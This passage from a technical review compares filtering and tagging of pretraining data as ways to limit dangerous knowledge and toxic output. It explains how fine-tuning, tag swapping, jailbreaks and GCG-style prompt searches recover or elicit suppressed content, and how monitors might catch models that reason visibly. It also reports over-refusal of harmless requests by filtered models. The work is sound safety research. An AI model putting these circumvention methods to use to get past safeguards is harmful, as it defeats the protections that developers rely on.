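How much a model knows about a subject depends largely on how much text on the subject it reads in training. If the corpus has *N* documents, the number of target documents that a model reads is

*bN*(1 − *r*) under filtering, and *bN* under tagging

Recall appears only in the first expression. In the running example, raising recall from 95% to 99% cuts the number of target documents in a filtered model's training data from 500 to 100. A tagged model trains on all 10,000 in both cases. Under the made-up rule from earlier sections, the better filter raises the loss on target text from 1.35 to 1.58 times the unfiltered level. The tagged model's loss stays at 1.00 times that level, even with a perfect classifier.

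Missed documents therefore largely determine how much target knowledge remains in a filtered model. A better classifier does almost nothing to keep that knowledge out of a tagged model, and could even help someone who is looking for it. With 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, half of the documents with the flag tag would be target content, up from 16%, so prompting with the tag would elicit that content more reliably.

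### Whether a tag can lock knowledge away

This argument assumes that people can elicit whatever the model has learned, and a tag might make that harder. If nearly all the target content in the training data follows a flag tag, the model might learn to use that knowledge only after that tag. After a clean tag, an ideal tagged model produces the same text as an ideal filtered model, so it should answer questions about the target subject equally badly.

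Real models probably fall well short of this. Training does not penalise them for using what they learned from text with one tag to predict text with the other. Training on the missed documents rewards it, because what the model learned from the 9,500 flagged target documents helps it predict the 500 tagged as clean.

The tag is also only one piece of evidence about what comes next. After a clean tag, the odds of target content are 1 to 1,881. If a user then asks a question that is 10,000 times as common in target documents as in benign ones, the odds become 10,000 to 1,881, a probability of about 84%. With no tag, the probability would be about 99%, so the clean tag makes only a modest difference once the question is specific enough.

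Anyone who has the weights can also replace the clean tag with a flag tag, or fine-tune the model until the tags no longer affect its output. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block both, but this only controls access to the knowledge, which is still in the weights.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. The researchers, working at the AI company Anthropic, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They note that conditional training would still have taught their models the harmful knowledge, which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) might then bring out. They did not test this. No published experiment seems to have measured how much harmful knowledge a model trained with tags outputs after a clean tag, or how quickly swapping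 the tag or fine-tuning the model undoes the separation.

The closest evidence comes from methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model. One of them, circuit breaking, trains small add-on modules to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, while leaving its activity on other text alone. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model and then fine-tuned the result on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the suppression quickly stopped working. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' biology scores, so the Wikipedia text was not teaching the biology, and the circuit-broken model must already have had it in its weights. Tagging works differently from circuit breaking, but it also leaves the knowledge in the weights, and it does not scramble the model's activity.

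Separation can remove knowledge if developers delete the part of the model that holds it. Shilov and colleagues do this with their removable parameters. Their Wikipedia model was trained on every biology article, yet after the erasure it needed as much fine-tuning to recover biology knowledge as a model trained with their stricter filter did. Knowledge absence therefore depends on whether the remaining weights have learned from the target content, not just on whether the model was trained on it. Tagging doesn't limit which weights learn from that content.

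### How well the biology filters held up

O'Brien and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that an imperfect filter can work. They attacked their 6.9-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning each one for two passes over 24,453 scientific papers of the kind the filter was designed to remove, about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only small add-on modules. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as models protected by suppression methods.

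This resistance is still limited. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time. The team that assembled the papers and the matching exam reported spending over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

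Whether the knowledge was absent to begin with depends on the test. The biology scores in the earlier table average two forms of the exam. In one, the model chooses from four options shown together. In the other, it never sees the options together, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Options shown together | Each answer scored separately |
|---|---|---|
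| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Keyword list in both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% |

The filtered model does no better than chance on the second form but scores ten points above chance on the first. Some of those ten points may come from test-taking skill. On the original exam, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, but weaker clues may remain.

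Too little training on multiple-choice questions doesn't explain why the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one. Extra training on such questions raised the scores of a filtered model and the unfiltered one by about two points each, so the gap stayed about the same.

The four filters in the earlier table probably have similar biology scores because their recall was similar, not because recall matters little. The neural classifier's threshold was very low, so it probably let few extra target documents through. The four filters would then differ mostly in their false alarms, which have little effect on how much virology a model learns.

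### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues got a weaker result. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text, with the same number of documents in each. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, measured from the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

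By this measure, filtering reduced the model's knowledge by a third. Both scores have a margin of 0.4 points, so if those margins are standard errors, the reduction is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. For the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 42% when the options are shown together and a complete loss when they are not.

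The two studies are hard to compare because their models and filters differ. Both took questions from the same public exam, but O'Brien and colleagues removed the ones that were easiest to guess. If some of the unfiltered Anthropic model's 8.7 points above chance came from clues in the answer options, filtering could not have removed those points, and the true loss of knowledge was larger than 33%. But Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and highlighted one that worked well, which may make the filter look slightly better than it is.

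They also compared classifiers, and the one with the best test score did not make the best filter. A large language model with written instructions about what counts as harmful reached an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.94 for a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Running the large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they ran the small one over it and tried adding the large one as a second step. The two-step filter did not reduce harmful knowledge. Accuracy on the dangerous questions was slightly higher than with no filter, though the increase is probably noise.

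The researchers suspect that their test documents caused the problem, because a language model wrote them and real web pages may look quite different. The order of the steps may also have contributed. If the large model reviewed only documents that the small one had flagged, it could only increase the number of missed documents, like the second stage of the biology filter.

A third filter also flagged documents containing many names from a list of dangerous agents and similar terms. Flagging more documents can only raise recall, but this filter did not consistently do better than the small model alone, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the same text.

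The researchers read samples of the flagged documents and found that the flags were correct. This checks precision, but reading flagged documents can't reveal the ones the classifier missed. Without an estimate of recall on the real corpus, there's no way to tell whether the remaining two-thirds came from missed documents, benign science or guessable questions. The experiment with randomly flipped labels is better evidence that classifier quality matters, although it was on medicine and used smaller models.

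### How quickly the knowledge comes back

An exam can miss knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. Fine-tuning is a stricter test, because a model that still has the knowledge in its weights should start using it again after training on only a little text.

Two groups compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that retrains a finished model so that its internal activity on target text looks random. Shilov and colleagues used the Wikipedia fine-tuning test described earlier, which ends when a model's loss on biology matches the unfiltered model's. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford ran a similar test with medical papers on models with 1.8 billion weights, choosing the learning rate that restored each model fastest. The second column gives the biology tokens needed, and the third gives the medical tokens needed as a multiple of the RMU model's.

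| Method | Biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine (Rathi and Radford) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on an unfiltered model | 13 million | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 85 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering neighbouring subjects too | 92 million | not tested |
| Masking the loss on flagged tokens | not tested | 3 |
| Replacing flagged tokens | not tested | 13 |

RMU came last in both experiments, as one would expect if it hides knowledge that remains in the weights. In the medical test, its loss started much higher than that of the filtered models but fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, so choosing a method by starting loss alone would have meant choosing the least durable one. RMU also lost its resistance faster than filtering as models grew.

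Document filtering beat RMU by a factor of 6.5 for biology but only 1.5 for medicine. Missed text is probably part of the reason, though the experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. A Wikipedia article is mostly about one subject, so a filter that removes biology articles removes most of the biology. Many of the web pages that passed the medical document filter still contained some medicine. Replacing individual tokens removes much of that too, and recovery then took nearly nine times as much text as it did after document filtering.

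The two biology filters used the same threshold but removed different subjects, and their results suggest a much smaller loss of protection. Leaving the neighbouring subjects in saved an attacker about 7 million tokens of fine-tuning, or 8% of the total.

This small gap is weaker evidence about missed documents than it seems. The reported recovery times are 50, 325 and 350 steps, all multiples of 25. If the researchers checked the loss only every 25 steps, a 25-step gap is the smallest they could have measured. Both filters also left biology in other places, such as biographies of naturalists, and the gap can't show the effect of text that both missed.

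The endpoint used to measure relearning also matters. Matching the unfiltered model's average loss requires relearning biology in general, but an attacker who wants one laboratory method could stop much earlier. A missed document that describes that method might save the attacker nearly all the work while hardly changing the average loss. The gap is best read as the effect of leaving some scattered, mostly general biology in a fairly small model's training data.

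### Looking it up or working it out

Even if a filter had perfect recall, so that the model never read a target document, a capable model might still find the information with a search tool or work it out from what it does know. Developers would then have put effort into filtering without keeping the information from the model once it was in use.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple form of lookup. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the summary in front of them. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt, so removing virology from the training text had not removed their ability to read about it.

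Circuit breaking did better here, because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. Adding it to a filtered model made the model resist these questions too. But none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the summaries.

One could conclude from this that filtering is redundant. To keep a model from using dangerous material it finds online, developers have to monitor it or train it to refuse. If those safeguards work, they should also stop a model that learned the material in pretraining, and if they fail, the model will look the material up, so the filter would add nothing in either case.

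However, safeguards usually work some of the time, and a filter can make them work more often. A model that knows a procedure can describe it in one short reply, while a model that doesn't has to search for it or reason at length, which gives a monitor more chances to notice. Rathi and Radford similarly expect that advanced models would have to reason visibly and at length about a subject missing from their training, which would make classifiers that watch the model harder to fool.

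This reply doesn't help with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without a monitor. Here, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with a search tool could read the results directly, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for their test, where a single summary contained the answer, but less convincing for a model that can find forty papers, notice where they disagree and explain the result to a beginner. Their models are too weak to settle this, since they lag behind others of the same size.

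The same ability is useful in models that a company runs itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give only vetted scientists access to a database of the removed material. The filtered model could then help those scientists without having the material in its weights.

It is harder to rule out that a filtered model will eventually work out the missing knowledge for itself. People once discovered all of this knowledge from more basic science, so a sufficiently capable model might do the same. But such reasoning is slow and can go wrong at any step. Much practical knowledge also comes from experiments, such as which of five plausible methods fails in the laboratory. A model could list the five without knowing which one to avoid. None of the experiments covered here tested how much a highly capable filtered model could reconstruct, so both sides rely mostly on argument.

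Developers could make inference harder by also removing the basic science. The three-fold slowdown in neighbouring subjects under the stricter Wikipedia filter suggests that this would do much harm for little benefit.

Lookup and inference also change which missed documents matter. Missing a document matters little if its facts appear on the first page of any web search and the model has a search tool, but a missed document that describes a rarely published laboratory trick may be the model's only way to learn it. Two filters with 95% recall could therefore offer very different protection, depending on which kind of document they miss.

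### How false alarms limit recall

False alarms matter for knowledge absence because they limit how high developers can set recall. In the running example, cutting the missed documents from 500 to 100 raises the share of benign text deleted from 5% to 17%.

A better classifier gives them a choice. In the running example, the bell curves for benign and target scores are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Suppose a new classifier moves the curves 4 standard deviations apart.

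| Classifier and setting | Missed documents | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 500 | 49,500 |
| New classifier, same recall | 500 | 9,200 |
| New classifier, same false alarm rate | 93 | 49,500 |

If developers use a more accurate filter at the same recall, they keep about 40,000 more benign documents, but the model trains on as much target content as before. To get a model that knows less about the target topic, they have to lower the threshold, which removes most of those benign documents again. Readers can't tell which of these the developers did from a report that the new filter is more accurate.

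At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance on ordinary chemistry and biology questions, which limited how much they could filter. The threshold they highlight caused no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless capabilities. A lower threshold might have removed more than a third of the measured knowledge, but it would probably have made their models worse at science.

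## Which errors matter for behavioural control

Missed documents are the main concern for behavioural control, as they are for knowledge absence, but for a different reason. In a tagged corpus, they are the model's only direct examples of target content following a clean tag.

### A clean tag against a prompt

Suppose a developer places a clean tag before everything a user types. The tag is evidence that benign text will follow, and the prompt may be evidence that it won't. Let *L* be the number of times likelier the prompt is in target documents than in benign ones. If the classifier's errors are random and the model matches the frequencies in its training data, the odds that it continues with target content are

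*L* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)

The last fraction is the tag's effect on the odds. In the running example, it divides them by 19. With 99% recall and the same false alarm rate, it would divide them by 95.

This gives the 84% chance from the previous section for a prompt 10,000 times more likely in target text than in benign text. To see why, suppose every target document opens like the prompt, and one benign document in 10,000 does. Among the documents with a clean tag, 500 target documents that the classifier missed and about 94 benign ones would open this way, and 500 out of 594 is 84%.

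The next table repeats the calculation for the bell-shaped scores used earlier. The last column gives the value of *L* at which target and benign continuations are equally likely. Without a tag, that value is 99.

| Recall | Tag divides the odds by | Target continuations when *L* is 10,000 | *L* for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 91% | 970 |
| 95% | 19 | 84% | 1,900 |
| 99% | 83 | 55% | 8,200 |
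| 99.9% | 580 | 15% | 57,000 |

At 99% recall, the tag divides the odds by 83 rather than 95, because the lower threshold also raises the false alarm rate to 17%. This loss is small. Halving the number of missed documents doubles the factor, while raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% at a fixed recall only lowers it from 19 to 16.

Even very high recall gives limited protection against a determined user. If each word of a prompt is twice as likely in target text as in other text, and each counts as independent evidence, a prompt of about 7 words gives an even chance of target content without tagging. With tagging, it takes 11 words at 95% recall and 16 at 99.9%.

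In the ideal case, filtering with the same classifier again gives the same result as tagging.

The calculation's most important assumption is that errors are random. If they are systematic, the relevant error rates are those for documents that resemble the prompt. For crude insults that the classifier catches 99.9% of the time, a clean tag divides the odds by 950. For a kind of insult that the classifier always misses, the tag has no effect. In the minority dialect from the earlier example, where the classifier flags half of the harmless text, the tag divides the odds by only 10, because so many harmless documents are missing from the clean-tagged text that the missed insults make up a larger share of what is left.

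Real models also don't match training frequencies exactly. A model may learn only weakly what the tag means, or it may learn "no insults after this tag" as a firm rule and ignore the rare exceptions. Developers can also change the frequencies by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model favour likelier tokens. If the choice came down to a single token, a common temperature of 0.7 would shrink a 1-in-1,900 chance of target content to about 1 in 48,000, but raise the 84% chance after the strong prompt to 92%.

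### Early results on toxic language

The first measurements come from Korbak and colleagues, who trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens, both tiny numbers by current standards. Their toxicity score is the average probability the detector assigns to a model's samples being toxic. It was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with tags, about 13 times lower. The scores of both the tagged and filtered models were still falling when training ended.

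The researchers ran the same comparison for personal information, such as email addresses, and for Python code that breaks a style guide. Filtering ranked first or second on conduct in all three tasks, but on personal information and code it reduced capability the most of the five methods they tried.

They measured that cost by how well a model predicts text written by GPT-3, a much larger model. This measure favours models trained in the ordinary way. The models differed less on another test. After fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, the models from the toxicity experiment averaged 72.1 with ordinary training, 71.4 with tags and 71.0 with filtering. Those gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

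To test the models against hostile prompts, Korbak and colleagues had another language model write new prompts based on the ones that had worked best so far, and placed the "good" tag before each one. Tagging made the models much harder to provoke on average. The most effective prompts against the ordinary model got replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. But the toxicity scores were still rising after ten rounds.

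The prompts that drew the most personal information from the tagged model were lists of email addresses. They produced 0.058 detected items per character, compared with 0.036 for the best prompt against the ordinary model, although the tagged model produced far fewer items on average. This fits the odds calculation, since a list of four or five addresses is very strong evidence that another address comes next.

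Tagging also worked better when it covered all of training. A model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013 on personal information, while the best model that received this kind of feedback only in the second half of training scored 0.0018. After ten rounds of hostile prompts, a model tagged throughout had the same score as a late-tagged model after one round.

### Thresholds for tagging and for filtering

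The closest thing to a direct comparison of classifier settings is in the appendix of the same paper. Korbak and colleagues trained tagged and filtered models at a range of thresholds, then chose settings for each method by weighing the models' behaviour against their similarity to GPT-3.

| Task | Tagging: a sentence or line gets "bad" if | Filtering: a document goes if its average is above |
|---|---|---|
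| Toxicity | its toxicity probability is above 0.056% | 0.078% |
| Personal information | it contains any detected item | about 1 item per 3,500 characters |
| Code style | it contains any detected violation | about 1 violation per 420 characters |

The chosen tagging thresholds are extremely strict. If the detector's probabilities were accurate, a sentence just above the toxicity threshold would be harmless more than 999 times out of 1,000, yet it gets a "bad" tag. The "bad" tag must therefore cover very many false alarms, and the model still behaved well after a "good" tag. This supports the prediction that behavioural control depends much more on keeping target content out of text tagged "good" than on keeping benign content out of text tagged "bad".

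This is weak support, though, because moving a threshold changes both the number of missed documents and the number of false alarms, and the two methods scored different units of text. There is also a reason to filter more leniently that is unrelated to the model's behaviour, since filtering deletes all flagged text and repeats the rest to fill the training budget.

### Scoring outputs with the tagging classifier

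A more serious problem with using these results to study label errors is that Korbak and colleagues scored the outputs with the same detectors that had placed the tags, so the test could not reveal what the detectors missed.

In the running example, if the classifier always misses the same 5% of target content, an ideal tagged model would write target content in 0.053% of its outputs after a clean tag, down from 1%. If the classifier had 50% recall, the rate would fall only to about 0.53%. In both cases, the same classifier would flag none of the outputs, so developers who used it to evaluate the model would measure a perfect result despite the remaining target content.

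Detector errors also don't explain the measured toxicity. Every sentence tagged "good" had scored below 0.056%, so by the detector's own standard no toxic sentences were missed. An ideal tagged model should have stayed below that level too, but the actual model averaged 0.11% without a prompt and 16% after the most effective prompts.

Most of this remaining toxicity probably comes from imperfect learning of the tags. The test also put the model in a situation it never saw in training, because no sentence that the detector labelled toxic had followed a "good" tag. These experiments therefore measure how well a small model follows its tags when the labels match the detector's output exactly. Label errors would add to the toxicity, but only a different classifier or human readers could detect the increase.

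### Removing unsafe text and marking it

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights, gave them ordinary assistant training that included examples of refusals, and then trained them further on school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but training on them tends to erode refusals learned late in training. The researchers then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, using a separate classifier built to judge whether a model has complied.

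| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only text graded 0 (safe for everyone) | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text graded 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals written from text graded 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens and a decoding method that uses them | about 8% |

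Training on only the safest text made the model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. Maini and colleagues conclude that the model could not learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it had never encountered. If they are right, the harm comes from correctly removing unsafe text rather than from classifier errors, and higher recall would make it worse. False alarms did little visible damage to general performance, since the two models averaged 42.8% and 42.7% on nine general tests.

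The five-point increase is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers give no margin of error for it. The larger decreases lower in the table are more convincing, but they come from adding text, so they don't show what the original unsafe documents contributed.

The researchers also tested whether developers could add the warning tokens later. A model with warnings in its pretraining text had an attack success rate of about 8%, compared with about 30% for a model that had them only in its fine-tuning data. This fits the late-tagging result for personal information. But the researchers say the second model had standard pretraining, so it may also have lacked the rewritten text, refusals and lessons. If so, the fall from 20% to 8% is a fairer measure of what the warnings add in pretraining, although it also includes the effect of the decoding method.

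### Choosing drafts by the warning token

That method, which Maini and colleagues call Safe Beam Search, repeatedly discards the half of the drafts most likely to be followed by the warning token. As shown earlier, random label errors don't change which drafts it should keep, because it only compares drafts with each other.

Random errors do more harm when the prompt strongly suggests target content. In the running example, if the prompt leaves even odds of target content, a draft that is twice as likely in target text as in other text has a 3.25% chance of a warning, and a draft that is half as likely has a 1.75% chance. After the prompt that is 10,000 times likelier in target text, the chances are 4.73% and 4.66%, ignoring what the model infers from the lack of warnings so far. The order is still correct, but a small mistake in the model's estimates could reverse it. A classifier with more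 errors would bring the two figures closer together.

Another limitation is that the method always discards half of the drafts. It keeps the less harmful half even when all of them are harmful. When all are harmless, which half it discards may depend on consistent false alarms. In a reply to a speaker of the minority dialect, it would tend to discard drafts in that dialect first.

Consistent misses cause the worst problem. Because of false alarms, a well-trained model would predict a warning with about 0.25% probability after ordinary benign text, but with zero probability after a kind of target content that the classifier always misses. The decoding method would therefore rank that content as safer than benign text and favour it whenever both appeared among the drafts.

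Maini and colleagues looked for the effects of false alarms but did not test for such blind spots. They gave the models 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful and counted the refusals. The models trained with their safety data refused no more often than the ordinary model, even though the classifiers had flagged too much text. The judge was the commercial model that had supplied the reference grades for the classifiers, so the judge and the classifiers might partly share a standard for what deserves a refusal.

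### When to start

In these experiments, the flagged text and its warnings appeared from the beginning of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. For the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training, they used only text graded safe. They then added the rewritten text and refusals from the earlier work, with or without the warning tokens.

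The best starting point depended on the decoding method. With the warning-based method, starting immediately gave the best results on most tests. With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest base models. After the further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best.

Sam and colleagues suggest that the decoding method depends on a reliable link between the warning and unsafe content, and that training with warnings for longer strengthens this link. In support of this, a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text more accurately when it used the internal activity of models trained with warnings from an early stage. Starting early might also help with random label errors, because a model needs more examples to learn what the warnings mean when they are noisier.

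The models that trained on safe text throughout were the least safe before assistant training, which agrees with the 43.8% result. The two studies share data and several researchers, so this confirmation is not fully independent. The comparison also differs, because the other models in the timing experiment had all trained on rewritten text and refusals. The result therefore shows that safe text alone is worse than safe text plus those additions, but not that it is worse than unfiltered text.

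The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply with a harmful request. With the warning-based decoding method, the models that started after 20% or 60% of training resisted the attack much better than those that started at once or never did. The timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary decoding. The odds calculation is of little use for attacks like this, because a string of seemingly random characters is about equally rare in target and benign documents.

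### Refusals after filtering

If models need to read unsafe text to learn to refuse, filtering should make refusals harder to teach. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested this with their medical filters. They trained chat models with 1.8 billion weights to refuse health questions but answer other requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times.

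| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masked on medical tokens | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
| Medical documents deleted | Only slightly above the rate for other requests | Many |

Replacing tokens made refusals easier to teach. Deleting documents made the model refuse harmless requests nearly as often as health questions, so it had hardly learned to distinguish the two.

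Rathi and Radford think that a model whose medical tokens were all replaced can learn when to refuse by separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. It has rarely or never trained on words like "catheter", so it can refuse when they appear. Toxicity is harder because insults mostly consist of ordinary words, which the model has read many times in harmless sentences.

A further test supports this explanation. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. In the filtered models, these classifiers distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in the unfiltered model, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both subjects could therefore teach a model to refuse questions about both, but would struggle to teach it to refuse questions about only one.

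If the explanation is right, both kinds of classifier error matter. Missed text makes part of the target subject familiar, so the model is less likely to refuse questions about it. False alarms make harmless subjects unfamiliar, so the model may refuse questions about them too. Document filtering produces many errors of both kinds because many documents mix medical and other text. This may be why it did so badly, though that was not tested directly.

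The loss masking result is also consistent with this explanation. The model trained with loss masking still read medical tokens as context, so they were more familiar to it than to the model trained with those tokens replaced, and it refused less often.

### The case for keeping bad text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue the opposite about toxic language. They trained models on corpora with different amounts of toxic text, then applied several methods of reducing toxic output. Models trained on more toxic text wrote more of it at first, but the methods worked better on them.

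Li and colleagues found a possible reason inside the models. Models trained on more toxic text recognised toxicity better, and their internal representation of toxicity overlapped less with their representations of other things. A correction can then target toxicity without disturbing as much else. The results suggest that too much toxic text makes toxicity harder to control again, but the researchers leave open how much is best.

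In a filtered corpus, the documents the filter missed are the only examples of toxic text left. They may help the model recognise what to avoid, but may also teach it to write toxic text. In the running example, a filter with 95% recall would leave 500 of the 10,000 target documents, and nobody knows whether that is enough to help with later training. Tagging avoids this trade-off because the model trains on all 10,000 whatever the recall. Better recall then moves documents from the clean tag to the flag tag.

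The two sets of findings conflict less than they first appear to. Maini and colleagues filtered whole texts, and Rathi and Radford also got poor refusals from filtering whole documents. The exception is token replacement, which worked for a subject with a large vocabulary of its own. It would probably work less well for insults, threats or manipulation. If every insulting word in a corpus were replaced, a model could still insult people with the remaining vocabulary, and it would have had fewer examples from which to learn to recognise insults.

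The tests also measured different things. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse questions about the removed subject and tested them straight away. Maini and colleagues trained theirs on unrelated mathematics before testing, to see whether the refusals would last. How long refusals would last after token replacement is unknown.

### Deleting some flagged text and tagging the rest

Developers who want both to limit what a model knows and to control what it writes could combine the methods. They would delete the documents the classifier is most confident about, put a flag tag on the uncertain ones, and put a clean tag on the rest. Nobody seems to have published a test of this scheme, but the running example suggests what to expect. The last row of the table shows the result of deleting documents above the 90% recall threshold and flagging those between that and the 99% threshold.

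| Scheme | Benign documents deleted | Target documents in training | Target content in clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering at 90% recall | 22,100 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Filtering at 99% recall | 166,000 | 100 | 0.012% |
| Tagging at 99% recall | 0 | 10,000 | 0.012% |
| Deleting and tagging | 22,100 | 1,000 | 0.012% |

In the ideal case, the combined scheme gives the same ordinary conduct as filtering at 99% recall while deleting far fewer benign documents. But the model trains on ten times as many target documents as it would with the 99% filter. Under the made-up loss rule, its loss on target text would be 1.26 times the unfiltered level instead of 1.58 times.

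The flag tag would also be less useful, because it would cover about 160 benign documents for every target document and the clearest examples of target content would be gone. The model would mostly learn to associate the tag with borderline benign text. A decoding method that relies on the tag would have to extrapolate from mild cases to severe ones.

Developers have little reason to delete flagged documents if they only want to control the model's behaviour. Tagging leaves the same clean text as deletion, and it keeps examples that may help the model recognise what to avoid. Deletion makes more sense when a document contains dangerous knowledge.

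Developers could therefore divide the work by subject, deleting text on weapons biology and tagging insults. Each classifier would miss some documents, and some documents would get the wrong treatment. If a page combined abuse with instructions for making a bomb, and only the abuse classifier flagged it, the page would stay in the corpus with a tag. The tag might be enough to control the insults, but the model would still learn the instructions.

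Among published designs, Maini and colleagues' design comes closest to this division because it treats text differently by grade. An error of one or two grades usually does limited harm. Their classifiers gave a grade below 3 to about a quarter of the test texts that deserved a 3 or higher, but gave a 0 to only about 5% of the texts that deserved at least a 1. Many of the undergraded texts would still have received a warning.

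Large false alarms are worse under this design than under plain tagging, because the pipeline turns text graded 4 or 5 into a conversation in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. If the researchers had graded text with the model that gave the page on robotic sunglasses a 4, they might have taught their own model to refuse questions about sunglasses.

None of these schemes deals with documents that the classifier confidently passes. In the running example, 100 target documents score below even the 99% recall threshold, and every scheme that uses the threshold leaves them in the clean text. These documents do the most harm if they are all about the same subject, because a clean tag then does little to stop the model from continuing a prompt about that subject.
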